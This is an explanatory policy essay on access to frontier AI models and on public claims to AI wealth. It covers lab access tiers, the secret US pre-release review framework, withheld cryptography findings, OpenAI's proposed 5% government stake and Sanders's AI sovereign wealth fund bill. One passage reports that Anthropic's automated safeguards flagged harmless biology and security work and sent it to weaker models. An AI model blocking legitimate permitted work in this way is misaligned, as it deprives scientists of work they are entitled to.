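No leading lab has publicly signed a windfall clause. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund comes closest, because its share of the company is supposed to grow as Anthropic does. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable, the fund could own 15% of it if each 50% step builds on the last, or 41% if each step equals 50% of the original baseline.

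Share value is also harder to hide than profit, since anyone can look up the price. But the additions are "at the board's discretion", so Anthropic could grow tenfold and add nothing. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees own no shares that the additions would dilute, so they could choose directors willing to make the additions.

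## Who decides who may use the most capable models?

None of Anthropic's pledges gives anyone the right to use Claude. The company decides separately who may use each model and at what price, and since June 2026 the US government has had a say too.

### What free users miss

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Most of these people pay nothing, and labs usually keep their best models for paying customers.

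Anthropic's most capable generally available model is Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists five subscription plans that include it, all of them paid. Developers pay by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. The price is $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. If a scientist asks it to work through 5 million tokens of papers and data and write 500,000 tokens of code and notes, the bill is:

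(5 × $8) + (0.5 × $40) = $60

In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median user valued a month of AI tools at about $11. A single AI job that costs $60 would take roughly ten days of average income in Kenya. Prices are falling, though, and the same job would have cost $75 on Fable 5.1.

How much people lose by using a weaker model depends on the task. On one coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 45.5%. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, Fable scored 41.3% and Opus 21.3%. A translator checking a letter probably wouldn't notice the difference, but someone running a small business with AI agents would.

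Labs also choose users by country. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the places they serve, and neither list includes China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported countries, so a Chinese firm's German subsidiary can't buy Claude either. Research programmes, by contrast, give access to people who couldn't otherwise afford a model, as OpenAI's sponsored places for academic biologists do.

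A lab that worries about misuse can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published small versions first and the full model nine months later. It has since staged access to particular abilities too. When it announced the wide release of its Astra model in September 2026, it limited the strongest cybersecurity features to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

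All these methods let the lab change its mind later, but publishing a model's weights is irreversible because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and can train away its safeguards. The developers of Kimi K3 and Qwen, two advanced Chinese models, have accepted that loss of control, while Anthropic and OpenAI have not done so for their best models.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic sells its best model under two names, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and only approved applicants can use Mythos. Anthropic limited access more tightly at first, giving an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to very few users in April 2026. It released the first Fable and Mythos pair in June, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts.

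Automated safeguards check each request sent to Fable. If they flag a request as risky, most Claude applications have an older, weaker model answer it instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Developers who build their own software on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves.

The safeguards also catch harmless work. Anthropic revised the biology safeguards on the first Fable model to reduce false alarms "substantially", which suggests there had been many.

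Most scientists probably lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The restrictions matter much more to people who design proteins or search software for flaws, because their work is most likely to trigger a fallback. They may include both the most valuable users and the most dangerous ones.

If safeguards get in the way of their legitimate work, security teams can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and life scientists to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved applicants get "adjusted safeguards", but Anthropic doesn't promise to remove them all. In its product description, Anthropic doesn't say who reviews applications, what evidence is enough or how refused applicants could appeal.

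A private company can generally turn away a customer without explaining why. Anthropic's trustees don't review individual applications for access. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but that power doesn't help a scientist whom OpenAI has refused.

There are good reasons for caution, since one bad approval could help someone build a weapon, and explaining each refusal in detail could teach impostors how to pass the checks. But the checks tend to favour applicants who are easy to verify. A large security company has lawyers, references and a compliance office, while a volunteer who maintains an encryption library used by millions may have only an email address and a public record of good work. Anthropic could let an independent reviewer privately reconsider refusals of applicants like the volunteer, without telling them how its checks work.

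### How the US government became a gatekeeper

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October on the legal site Lawfare, described the Trump administration's approach as a de facto licensing system. No law requires a lab to get permission before releasing a model, but labs now behave as though they need it.

The system grew out of Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a voluntary framework for new models. Developers would give the government access for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that it couldn't have done so without relying on an existing law or asking Congress for a new one.

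Ten days later the Commerce Department did rely on an existing law, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans. Both became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

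The government acted after Amazon researchers got information from Fable about how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic argued that other capable models could have found the same software flaw. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer called the decision arbitrary because the government had not formally tested the model or agreed in advance what would make a model too dangerous. It also pointed out that the administration's existing dispute with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company.

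Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of "trusted partners", at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as entities the federal government had vetted. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

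Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other lab. The think tank is on the political left, but the timing supports its argument, because OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best products overnight. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it also limits risky features by choice. Even so, the request was harder to refuse because the government had just shown what could happen to a lab that said no.

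The reviews may go further than the two public cases. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA's work was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He didn't name the models, so outsiders can't judge whether the decisions were sensible.

### Sixty secret pages

The administration finished its framework at the end of July and has not published it. On 1 September the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

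The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government still declined to hand over the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The government's letter of 30 October included an index of what it was keeping back. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

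| Records | Pages | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | The framework itself, dated 31 July |
| 1 | 7 | A draft executive order, which the government cites on its legal authority |
| 28 | 46 | Messages telling labs which partners may use a model before its release |

The 28 messages are the closest thing to a public decision about who may use the most capable models. The government says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that labs propose their customers and officials then clear them. If so, a university or hospital that isn't already a customer would have little chance of early access, however useful its work was.

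The government says disclosure could gravely damage national security, which is believable for some of the material. A description of the tests could help a lab or a hacker get around them, and a list of companies with early access would be useful to spies. It is much harder to see why the public can't know which models the framework covers, how long a review may take or what a rejected developer can do about it. Conner notes that even the framework's scope is unclear, as is whether labs under it may share models with foreign governments.

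Secrecy also helps the largest companies. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) points out that the big developers have read the rules, while most open-source developers were left out of the preview. The framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so their developers may have nothing to comply with yet. But a start-up planning its first closed frontier model would have to raise money without knowing what the government will require.

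### Would public rules be fairer?

American laboratories need federal permission to work with the bacteria that cause anthrax. The government publishes the list of dangerous organisms and the conditions for registration, and a laboratory it refuses can appeal in writing. Officials have to apply the same rules to everyone, and a court can check whether they did. A biologist whom Anthropic turns away has none of these protections, though the concern about weapons is much the same.

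A similar system for AI would make the gatekeeper answerable to someone other than its shareholders. It could also replace each company's separate investigation with one decision that every company recognised, so a scientist at a small university would need to prove only once that their laboratory was real and secure.

The usual objection to a new agency is that companies would capture it or politicians would misuse it. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, replies that the current arrangement is already vulnerable to these problems, because without a proper institution, unverified corporate claims determine public outcomes. In the June shutdown, for example, one company's report led the government to restrict another company's product. An agency with its own testers would at least have had to check the report first.

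But the government's record in 2026 is a strong argument against giving it this power without limits. Conner imagines an administration granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Nobody has shown that this happened, but nobody outside could find out if it did, because the names of the approved partners are secret.

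Delay is a weaker objection so far. The public got GPT-5.6 about 12 days late, which is acceptable if the government was looking for serious dangers. Stratfor warned that restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Twelve days seems too short to have either effect, but the overnight loss of Fable gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer models that Washington can't switch off.

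Equal treatment is harder to achieve. Export controls sort people by nationality, and about 96% of the world's people are not American. Anthropic's stated mission is to benefit humanity in the long term, yet its foreign users could not vote for the officials who cut them off. A U.S. government rule could treat every American applicant fairly and still exclude a hospital in Nairobi that a lab would willingly have served.

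Public rules have advantages when the government publishes them, gives reasons for its decisions and allows appeals, but the US system currently does none of these. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the decision. That seems better than the secret framework or the labs' own discretion. The NSA could keep doing the technical tests, since VandeHei reports that no other federal agency has the staff for them. A civilian agency could then make the final decision under published rules.

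Such a law would do nothing about price. An approved hospital would still have to pay whatever the lab charged.

### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Labs can withhold what their models discover as well as the models themselves. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that keeps internet traffic secure. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, a software update can't repair them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

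The companies told the US government about the findings and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to them and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone else develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic makes some of this work public. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. The company seems to publish unless someone is at risk, which is a reasonable rule.

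Security researchers follow a similar rule with ordinary software flaws. They tell the manufacturer privately, wait a few months for a fix and then publish. Flaws in cryptography are harder to handle because no single manufacturer can replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many banks and hospitals will take longer, so the findings may have to stay secret for years.

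In the meantime, the two labs and the US government have an advantage because they know the details and can decide which of their systems to fix first. Everyone else has the NSA's public advice to move to the new standards, which is useful but general. A bank in Nairobi, for example, has to decide how much to spend without knowing how serious the weakness is. The joint statement doesn't mention the companies informing any other government.

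The NSA's advice on secrecy isn't neutral, because a weakness that endangers American banks can also help the agency read foreign messages. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company. By then, hackers had obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. They later leaked it, and attackers used it in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Nothing suggests that the agency is withholding the new findings, and it has publicly urged faster migration.

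The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked the labs for a pause, but said it was unclear whether all of them had complied. By his account, the labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says the NSA has since disputed the reports. The labs' joint statement announced no pause.

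Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that labs should disclose dangerous findings carefully and coordinate with governments. But she argues that people trust a code because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. If others can find the same weakness, a pause leaves defenders unaware of it without stopping attackers. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on the company's success.

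A pause could still help if only a few American labs had enough computing power to find these weaknesses. But it would have to last until most of the world had replaced its cryptography, and rivals would have to stay behind until then. Goldwasser's position is more convincing because the replacement may take years and AI is improving quickly.

Her argument leaves open who should decide when to publish. The labs now decide, in consultation with one government. A panel with cryptographers from several countries would make leaks more likely, but would also make it harder for one spy agency or company to keep a secret for its own advantage.

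### Public models and public computers

A government can also avoid the labs' gatekeeping by paying for its own model. Switzerland has done this with Apertus, which two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, and people can use the model without applying for access.

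A standard rule of thumb gives the computing needed to train such a model:

6 × parameters × tokens

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip manages about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that takes around 5.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 to $3 an hour, the final training run would cost $12 million to $17 million, or about ten minutes of combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The full cost was higher, because this estimate leaves out salaries, experiments and the smaller version of the model.

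The low price also shows how far Apertus is from the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, roughly three times as many as Apertus took, and GPT-4 came out two and a half years earlier. Better methods can make up for some missing computing power, but not for a gap that has kept growing since. Apertus can help a Swiss office summarise documents without sending them abroad, but it can't replace Fable for a team that needs an AI agent to work on a hard problem for days.

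Public computers are a cheaper way to widen access to research. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, and researchers apply for time on it through public calls. They can train their own models or run open ones, and study them in ways that a company selling access to a closed model wouldn't allow. But Isambard-AI too is small beside the labs' own data centres. At recent exchange rates, it cost about as much as the four companies' combined capital spending over three and a half hours.

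A government could instead buy frontier access for its scientists and hospitals. They would no longer have to worry about price, but the lab would still set the terms, and the US government could still withdraw the model. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June, every customer lost access at once. Nobody outside a hospital can switch off a copy of Apertus running on the hospital's own computers. For some users, that may matter more than a higher test score.

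Switzerland can give Apertus to everyone partly because the model isn't capable enough to be very dangerous. If a government spent the billions needed to build a public equivalent of Mythos, it almost certainly wouldn't publish the weights, because the system could find flaws in the country's own power grid. The government would have to check applicants too, but it could publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal to a court.

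## How could governments claim a share of AI wealth for the public?

A public model like Apertus gives people AI they can use, but no share of the money that private AI companies earn. A government can claim some of that money by taxing the companies, accepting shares they donate, or legally requiring them to hand over shares. American politicians and AI companies proposed all three in 2026.

| | Taxes | Donated shares | Compulsory share transfer |
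|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company's owners, and often its customers | Existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink | Existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink much more |
| When money arrives | Every year, though a profits tax raises nothing until there are profits | When the company pays dividends or the fund sells shares | When the company pays dividends or the fund sells shares |
| Who votes the shares | Nobody, as the state gets no shares | Whoever the deal names, possibly nobody | A public body |
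| Who receives the returns | Whoever lawmakers choose | Citizens, in OpenAI's version | Americans, through spending that Congress approves |

Governments can raise similar amounts by taxing a company or owning shares in it. The federal government already takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable corporate profit. If it also owned 5% of a company, it would have a claim on 5% of the remaining 79 cents, or about 4 cents. Raising the company's tax rate from 21% to 25% would bring in about the same amount. Shares would also give the government votes and a claim it could sell before the company made any profit.

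### Taxing AI when wages shrink

Most US federal revenue comes from taxes on work. In the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office, payroll taxes raised about $1.75 trillion and corporate income tax about $450 billion. Individual income tax, most of it on wages, raised more than both together. If AI reduced wages by 10%, payroll taxes alone would raise around $175 billion less each year. Corporate tax revenue would have to rise by nearly 40% to fill that gap, and more people would need government help at the same time.

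The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what to tax instead in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They separate two stages. In the first, AI has replaced much human labour, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on consumption could then become the main source of revenue. People who live off AI shares would pay these taxes whenever they spend, and the taxes wouldn't make data centres more expensive to build. Economists' usual worry about consumption taxes, that they make work less rewarding, matters less when few people work.

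In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources to run and expand themselves. Human consumption becomes such a small part of the economy that taxing it can't raise enough revenue, so governments have to tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting. A forester who cuts more trees this year has fewer growing next year, and the best rate depends on how much people value the future.

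A simple example shows why. Suppose AI systems worth $100 billion grow by 20% a year, and the state then takes a fixed percentage of them:

| Tax on the systems' value | Revenue in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6bn | $20bn | $72bn |
| 10% | $12bn | $24bn | $52bn |

The higher tax raises more money each year until about year 14, and less after that. People who have just lost their jobs would have good reason to prefer it anyway.

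Other economists have studied whether governments should tax automation now. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. An employer can therefore save money by replacing a person with a program that does the job no better. A higher tax on AI would reduce that tax advantage.

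In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) model a robot tax that helps while people who trained for routine jobs are still working. The tax should fall to zero once they retire, because younger people can choose other careers. The assumption that they can do so is reasonable for factory robots, but it may fail for AI that can do most kinds of office work, since a student might not know which career to choose.

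The main weakness of a profits tax is its timing, because a company owes nothing while it is losing money, as OpenAI is. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would avoid this problem by giving the government perhaps 3% of the revenue whenever a customer paid to use a model. The table applies this rate to OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion and to four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. It also shows what each company would contribute if it donated 5% of its shares and the government paid out 5% of their value each year.

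| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 21% tax on profits | $0 | about $1.6bn a year |
| 3% tax on revenue | $1.5bn a year | $2.0bn a year |
| 5% payout from a 5% stake | $2.1bn a year | $3.8bn a year |

The revenue tax raises roughly half to two thirds as much as the donated stake, but in cash. Customers may end up paying it, however. If OpenAI raised its prices by 3%, a hospital and a gambling company would pay the same rate. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government does better to tax what people finally consume than the inputs businesses use to produce it. A tax on every token would apply to both consumers' and businesses' use of AI.

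In 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included taxes on computing or tokens, value-added taxes, and national wealth funds that own stakes in AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), it has since supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people assets in advance, with priority for those whose jobs AI threatens. Amodei has also proposed a universal basic income paid for by taxes on AI firms, according to Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026). In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned other wealthy people that they would get a badly designed tax if they didn't support a well-designed one.

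### OpenAI's public wealth fund and the 5% stake

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas it described as "intentionally early and exploratory". The Decoder reported that they include higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. The idea that attracted the most attention was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Next Web (2026), AI companies would donate shares to a common pool and citizens would receive the returns.

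Altman had already offered the Trump administration a stake in OpenAI in 2025. He imagined a cross between Alaska's oil fund and Trump Accounts, the new tax-favoured investment accounts for American children, Semafor reported. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported talks about giving the government 5% of the company. At the $852 billion valuation:

5% × $852bn = $42.6bn

5% × $42.6bn = $2.13bn a year

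$2.13bn ÷ 342 million Americans ≈ $6 each a year

At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has since sought, the payment would be about $9. Altman wanted other labs to join, and a 5% stake in Anthropic would add about $11. The money would be welcome but wouldn't replace anyone's wages.

The OpenAI Foundation would bear part of the cost. If OpenAI issued new shares for the government, every existing stake would shrink by 5%, and the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion at the $852 billion valuation. A charity for all of humanity would in effect make a large gift to Americans. Its directors could perhaps defend this as a way to keep good relations with a government that can block OpenAI's models, but that is a commercial reason.

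The government would also need somewhere to put the shares. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025) explains that the accounts may hold only broad funds that track the US stock market, so under Bessent's plan officials would have to sell the OpenAI shares first or persuade Congress to change the rule. Dividing $42.6 billion equally among some 73 million American children would give each a one-time sum of about $580.

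Axios expected that the deal itself would need an act of Congress. It called the talks very preliminary and quoted investors who thought the offer looked like a public relations stunt. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Such suspicions are hard to dismiss because, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, the news came six days after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI was therefore discussing a gift with officials who were still deciding whether it could sell its best product.

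On 9 July, Altman told CNBC that reports about a 5% stake contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). There has been no public sign of an agreement since. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported that the White House hadn't disclosed how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one.

### Senator Sanders's 50% tax

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants ten times as much, and would make it compulsory. On 18 June 2026 he published the text of a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would apply to any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" covers only models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so GPT-4 would count and Apertus would not.

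Each company would owe a one-time tax of half its shares, paid in newly issued ones. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury rather than hand over 50 existing ones, so the Treasury would own 100 out of 200. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

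The tax is "one-time" only for companies that never issue shares again. Whenever a company sold new shares or gave them to staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose OpenAI had already paid the tax when it sold investors about 14.3% of the company for $122 billion. The fund would have stayed at 50%, so the whole 14.3% would have come out of the other owners' half:

50% − 14.3% = 35.7%

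Those owners would have lost 29% of their stake instead of 14%. This would matter little to a company that pays for its data centres out of profits, but it would make raising money much more expensive for OpenAI and other labs that depend on investors.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. No party could hold more than four seats. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for them for five years afterwards.

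The commission would also appoint as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced profits. OpenAI Group's directors must ignore shareholders' interests in decisions about safety, but may consider them in decisions about prices. Low prices for users aren't among the public directors' five goals, but these directors could vote for cheaper access for hospitals if they thought it served one of them.

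Roll Call (2026) said in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Could the fund pay everyone $1,000?

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The division is correct:

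5% × $7tn = $350bn

$350bn ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,023

The $7 trillion is harder to check, because the announcement doesn't list the companies behind it. Half of $14 trillion is much more than the AI labs could supply. Half of OpenAI, at $852 billion, and half of Anthropic, at about $1.5 trillion based on its November share price, would give the fund $1.2 trillion. That would pay each American about $170 a year. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and the AI businesses of companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft would have to provide the rest of the $7 trillion.

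Those AI businesses don't yet exist as separate companies. The tax would apply only to Alphabet's AI operations, and the bill would give the company 90 days to split them off. AT&T had almost two years to break up its telephone monopoly in the 1980s. Investors would also have to value an AI business without the search engine that pays for it, so any estimate of the fund's size is very rough.

The fund would also have trouble finding cash for its payouts, because it would own shares and the bill states that no payout shall require it to sell them. Even if all of Alphabet counted as an AI business, and Alphabet and Nvidia paid out their combined annual profits of about $252 billion, the fund's half would be $126 billion, about a third of what it needed. The commission could choose to sell shares, but then the public would own less each year.

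The dividend is not guaranteed either. The bill only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, on direct payments or on needs such as health care and housing. Congress would still have to pass a law each time, and might choose to reduce the deficit instead.

### What would happen to the OpenAI Foundation?

Sanders's tax would cut the OpenAI Foundation's estimated 22.3% stake in OpenAI Group to about 11.2%. At the $852 billion valuation, that would move about $95 billion from a charity meant to benefit all of humanity to a fund for Americans.

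The Foundation's control would shrink too. The bill requires companies to issue new shares in every class, in proportion to existing shares, and overrides any approval requirement in their charters. The commission would therefore receive as many Class N shares as the Foundation holds. Presumably, neither could outvote the other when choosing OpenAI Group's directors, and the bill contains no way to break a tie. Anthropic would likewise have to create a second Class T share, so its trustees could no longer elect their directors alone.

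The bill would also bar an AI company from sharing any director with an organisation that isn't an AI company. Read literally, this would force the nine people who sit on both OpenAI boards to give up one of their seats within 90 days, ending an overlap that both attorneys general left mostly alone. The Foundation would then have a board that doesn't run the business, though with half the shares and half the votes.

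Microsoft could not keep its OpenAI stake either, because no company with another line of business could own an AI company. That ban would exclude the kind of investor that funded OpenAI's growth after donations fell short, though Sanders may well see it as an advantage.

### What keeps Alaska's and Norway's funds going

Sanders points to Norway and Alaska as evidence that public wealth funds work. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Politicians can spend only the fund's earnings, not its principal. According to a summary of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund has over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each Alaskan.

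The dividend has less protection than the principal. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half to help close a budget gap. The next year, the state's Supreme Court ruled that legislators may set the dividend's size each year, as they do with other spending. Residents received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's dividend would depend on Congress in much the same way.

Alaska also protects its budget from sudden drops in the market. It can withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value over five years, so one bad year has a limited effect. Sanders's bill averages over only one year. If AI shares halved and stayed at that level for a year, his $1,000 payment would fall to about $500. His office says that companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but families who relied on the payment would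 still lose half of it.

Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. The state collects the money by taxing oil companies' profits at 78% and by owning stakes in oil fields and in the oil company Equinor. The fund invests all of it in thousands of companies abroad, and the government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year. The fund lost 14% in 2022 without causing a budget crisis.

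Norway uses its oil money to buy assets other than oil. An American AI fund that kept its original shares would instead leave everyone's dividend dependent on one industry. The commission could copy Norway by gradually selling AI shares and buying others, but it would lose shareholder votes in the AI companies as it sold.

Oil is also easier to claim than AI wealth. Alaska owned the land under Prudhoe Bay, and an oil company that disliked the royalty couldn't move the oil field to another state. Cameron, who writes the newsletter Slightly Wonky, similarly argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) that Silicon Valley companies differ too much from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. AI companies depend on researchers who can resign, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, and on models that a competitor may overtake in months.

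Sanders treats AI as a public resource because companies trained their models on the books, code and conversations of millions of people. This is a good reason for the public to receive something, but it doesn't show that the public should receive half, because the companies also supplied chips, research and money.

### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns part of OpenAI gains when OpenAI's share price rises, but it also decides whether OpenAI may release its next model. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observed that even small stakes would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow.

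A 5% stake would give the government only a weak incentive to protect AI companies' value. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose $4.3 billion on paper, which is very little compared with federal spending of about $7 trillion a year. A 50% stake in the whole industry would create a stronger incentive. A safety law that lowered every AI company's value by a tenth would cut each American's $1,000 payment by $100, and politicians who voted for it would have to explain the cut to voters.

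The government already has a milder version of this conflict, because it taxes AI companies' profits. It can also separate ownership from regulation. Norway owns about two thirds of Equinor, and a separate agency regulates offshore safety. Under Sanders's bill, the commission would vote the shares and other officials would review the models. But the commission would be part of the Treasury, whose secretary took part in the talks with OpenAI about releasing GPT-5.6.

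Politicians might also misuse the votes. American Action Forum warns that companies with public directors could compete for the White House's favour, or use those directors to lobby for rules that keep out new rivals. It also doubts that one commission could send directors to every AI company without coordinating them. The bill forbids such coordination, but all the directors would pursue the same five goals.

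These are serious concerns, particularly after the secret model reviews of 2026. The commissioners would have some independence because they would serve fixed terms and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But that protection may not hold, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several agencies with similar safeguards while their lawsuits continued.

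Even Norway's fund can't avoid politics entirely. It won't own more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company, and it publishes how it will vote before shareholders' meetings. Yet in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules on selling shares, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its stakes in the largest American technology companies.

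A government that owns shares in a company can avoid most misuse of them by giving up its votes. When the US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It paid with about $8.9 billion in grants that Congress had already approved for chipmaking. The investment was a good one, as Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios, though chip shares in general had risen too. But the voting agreement left the public with almost no say in what Intel does. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, nevertheless warned that public stakes could lead to nationalisation, and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

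Supporters of public ownership want shareholder votes as well as money. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. But if the aim is only to share money, a tax does that without making the government an owner. The votes are worth the risk of government ownership only if the public wants to influence decisions that regulation can't easily reach, such as which customers a company offers low prices.

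### Could companies leave, or win in court?

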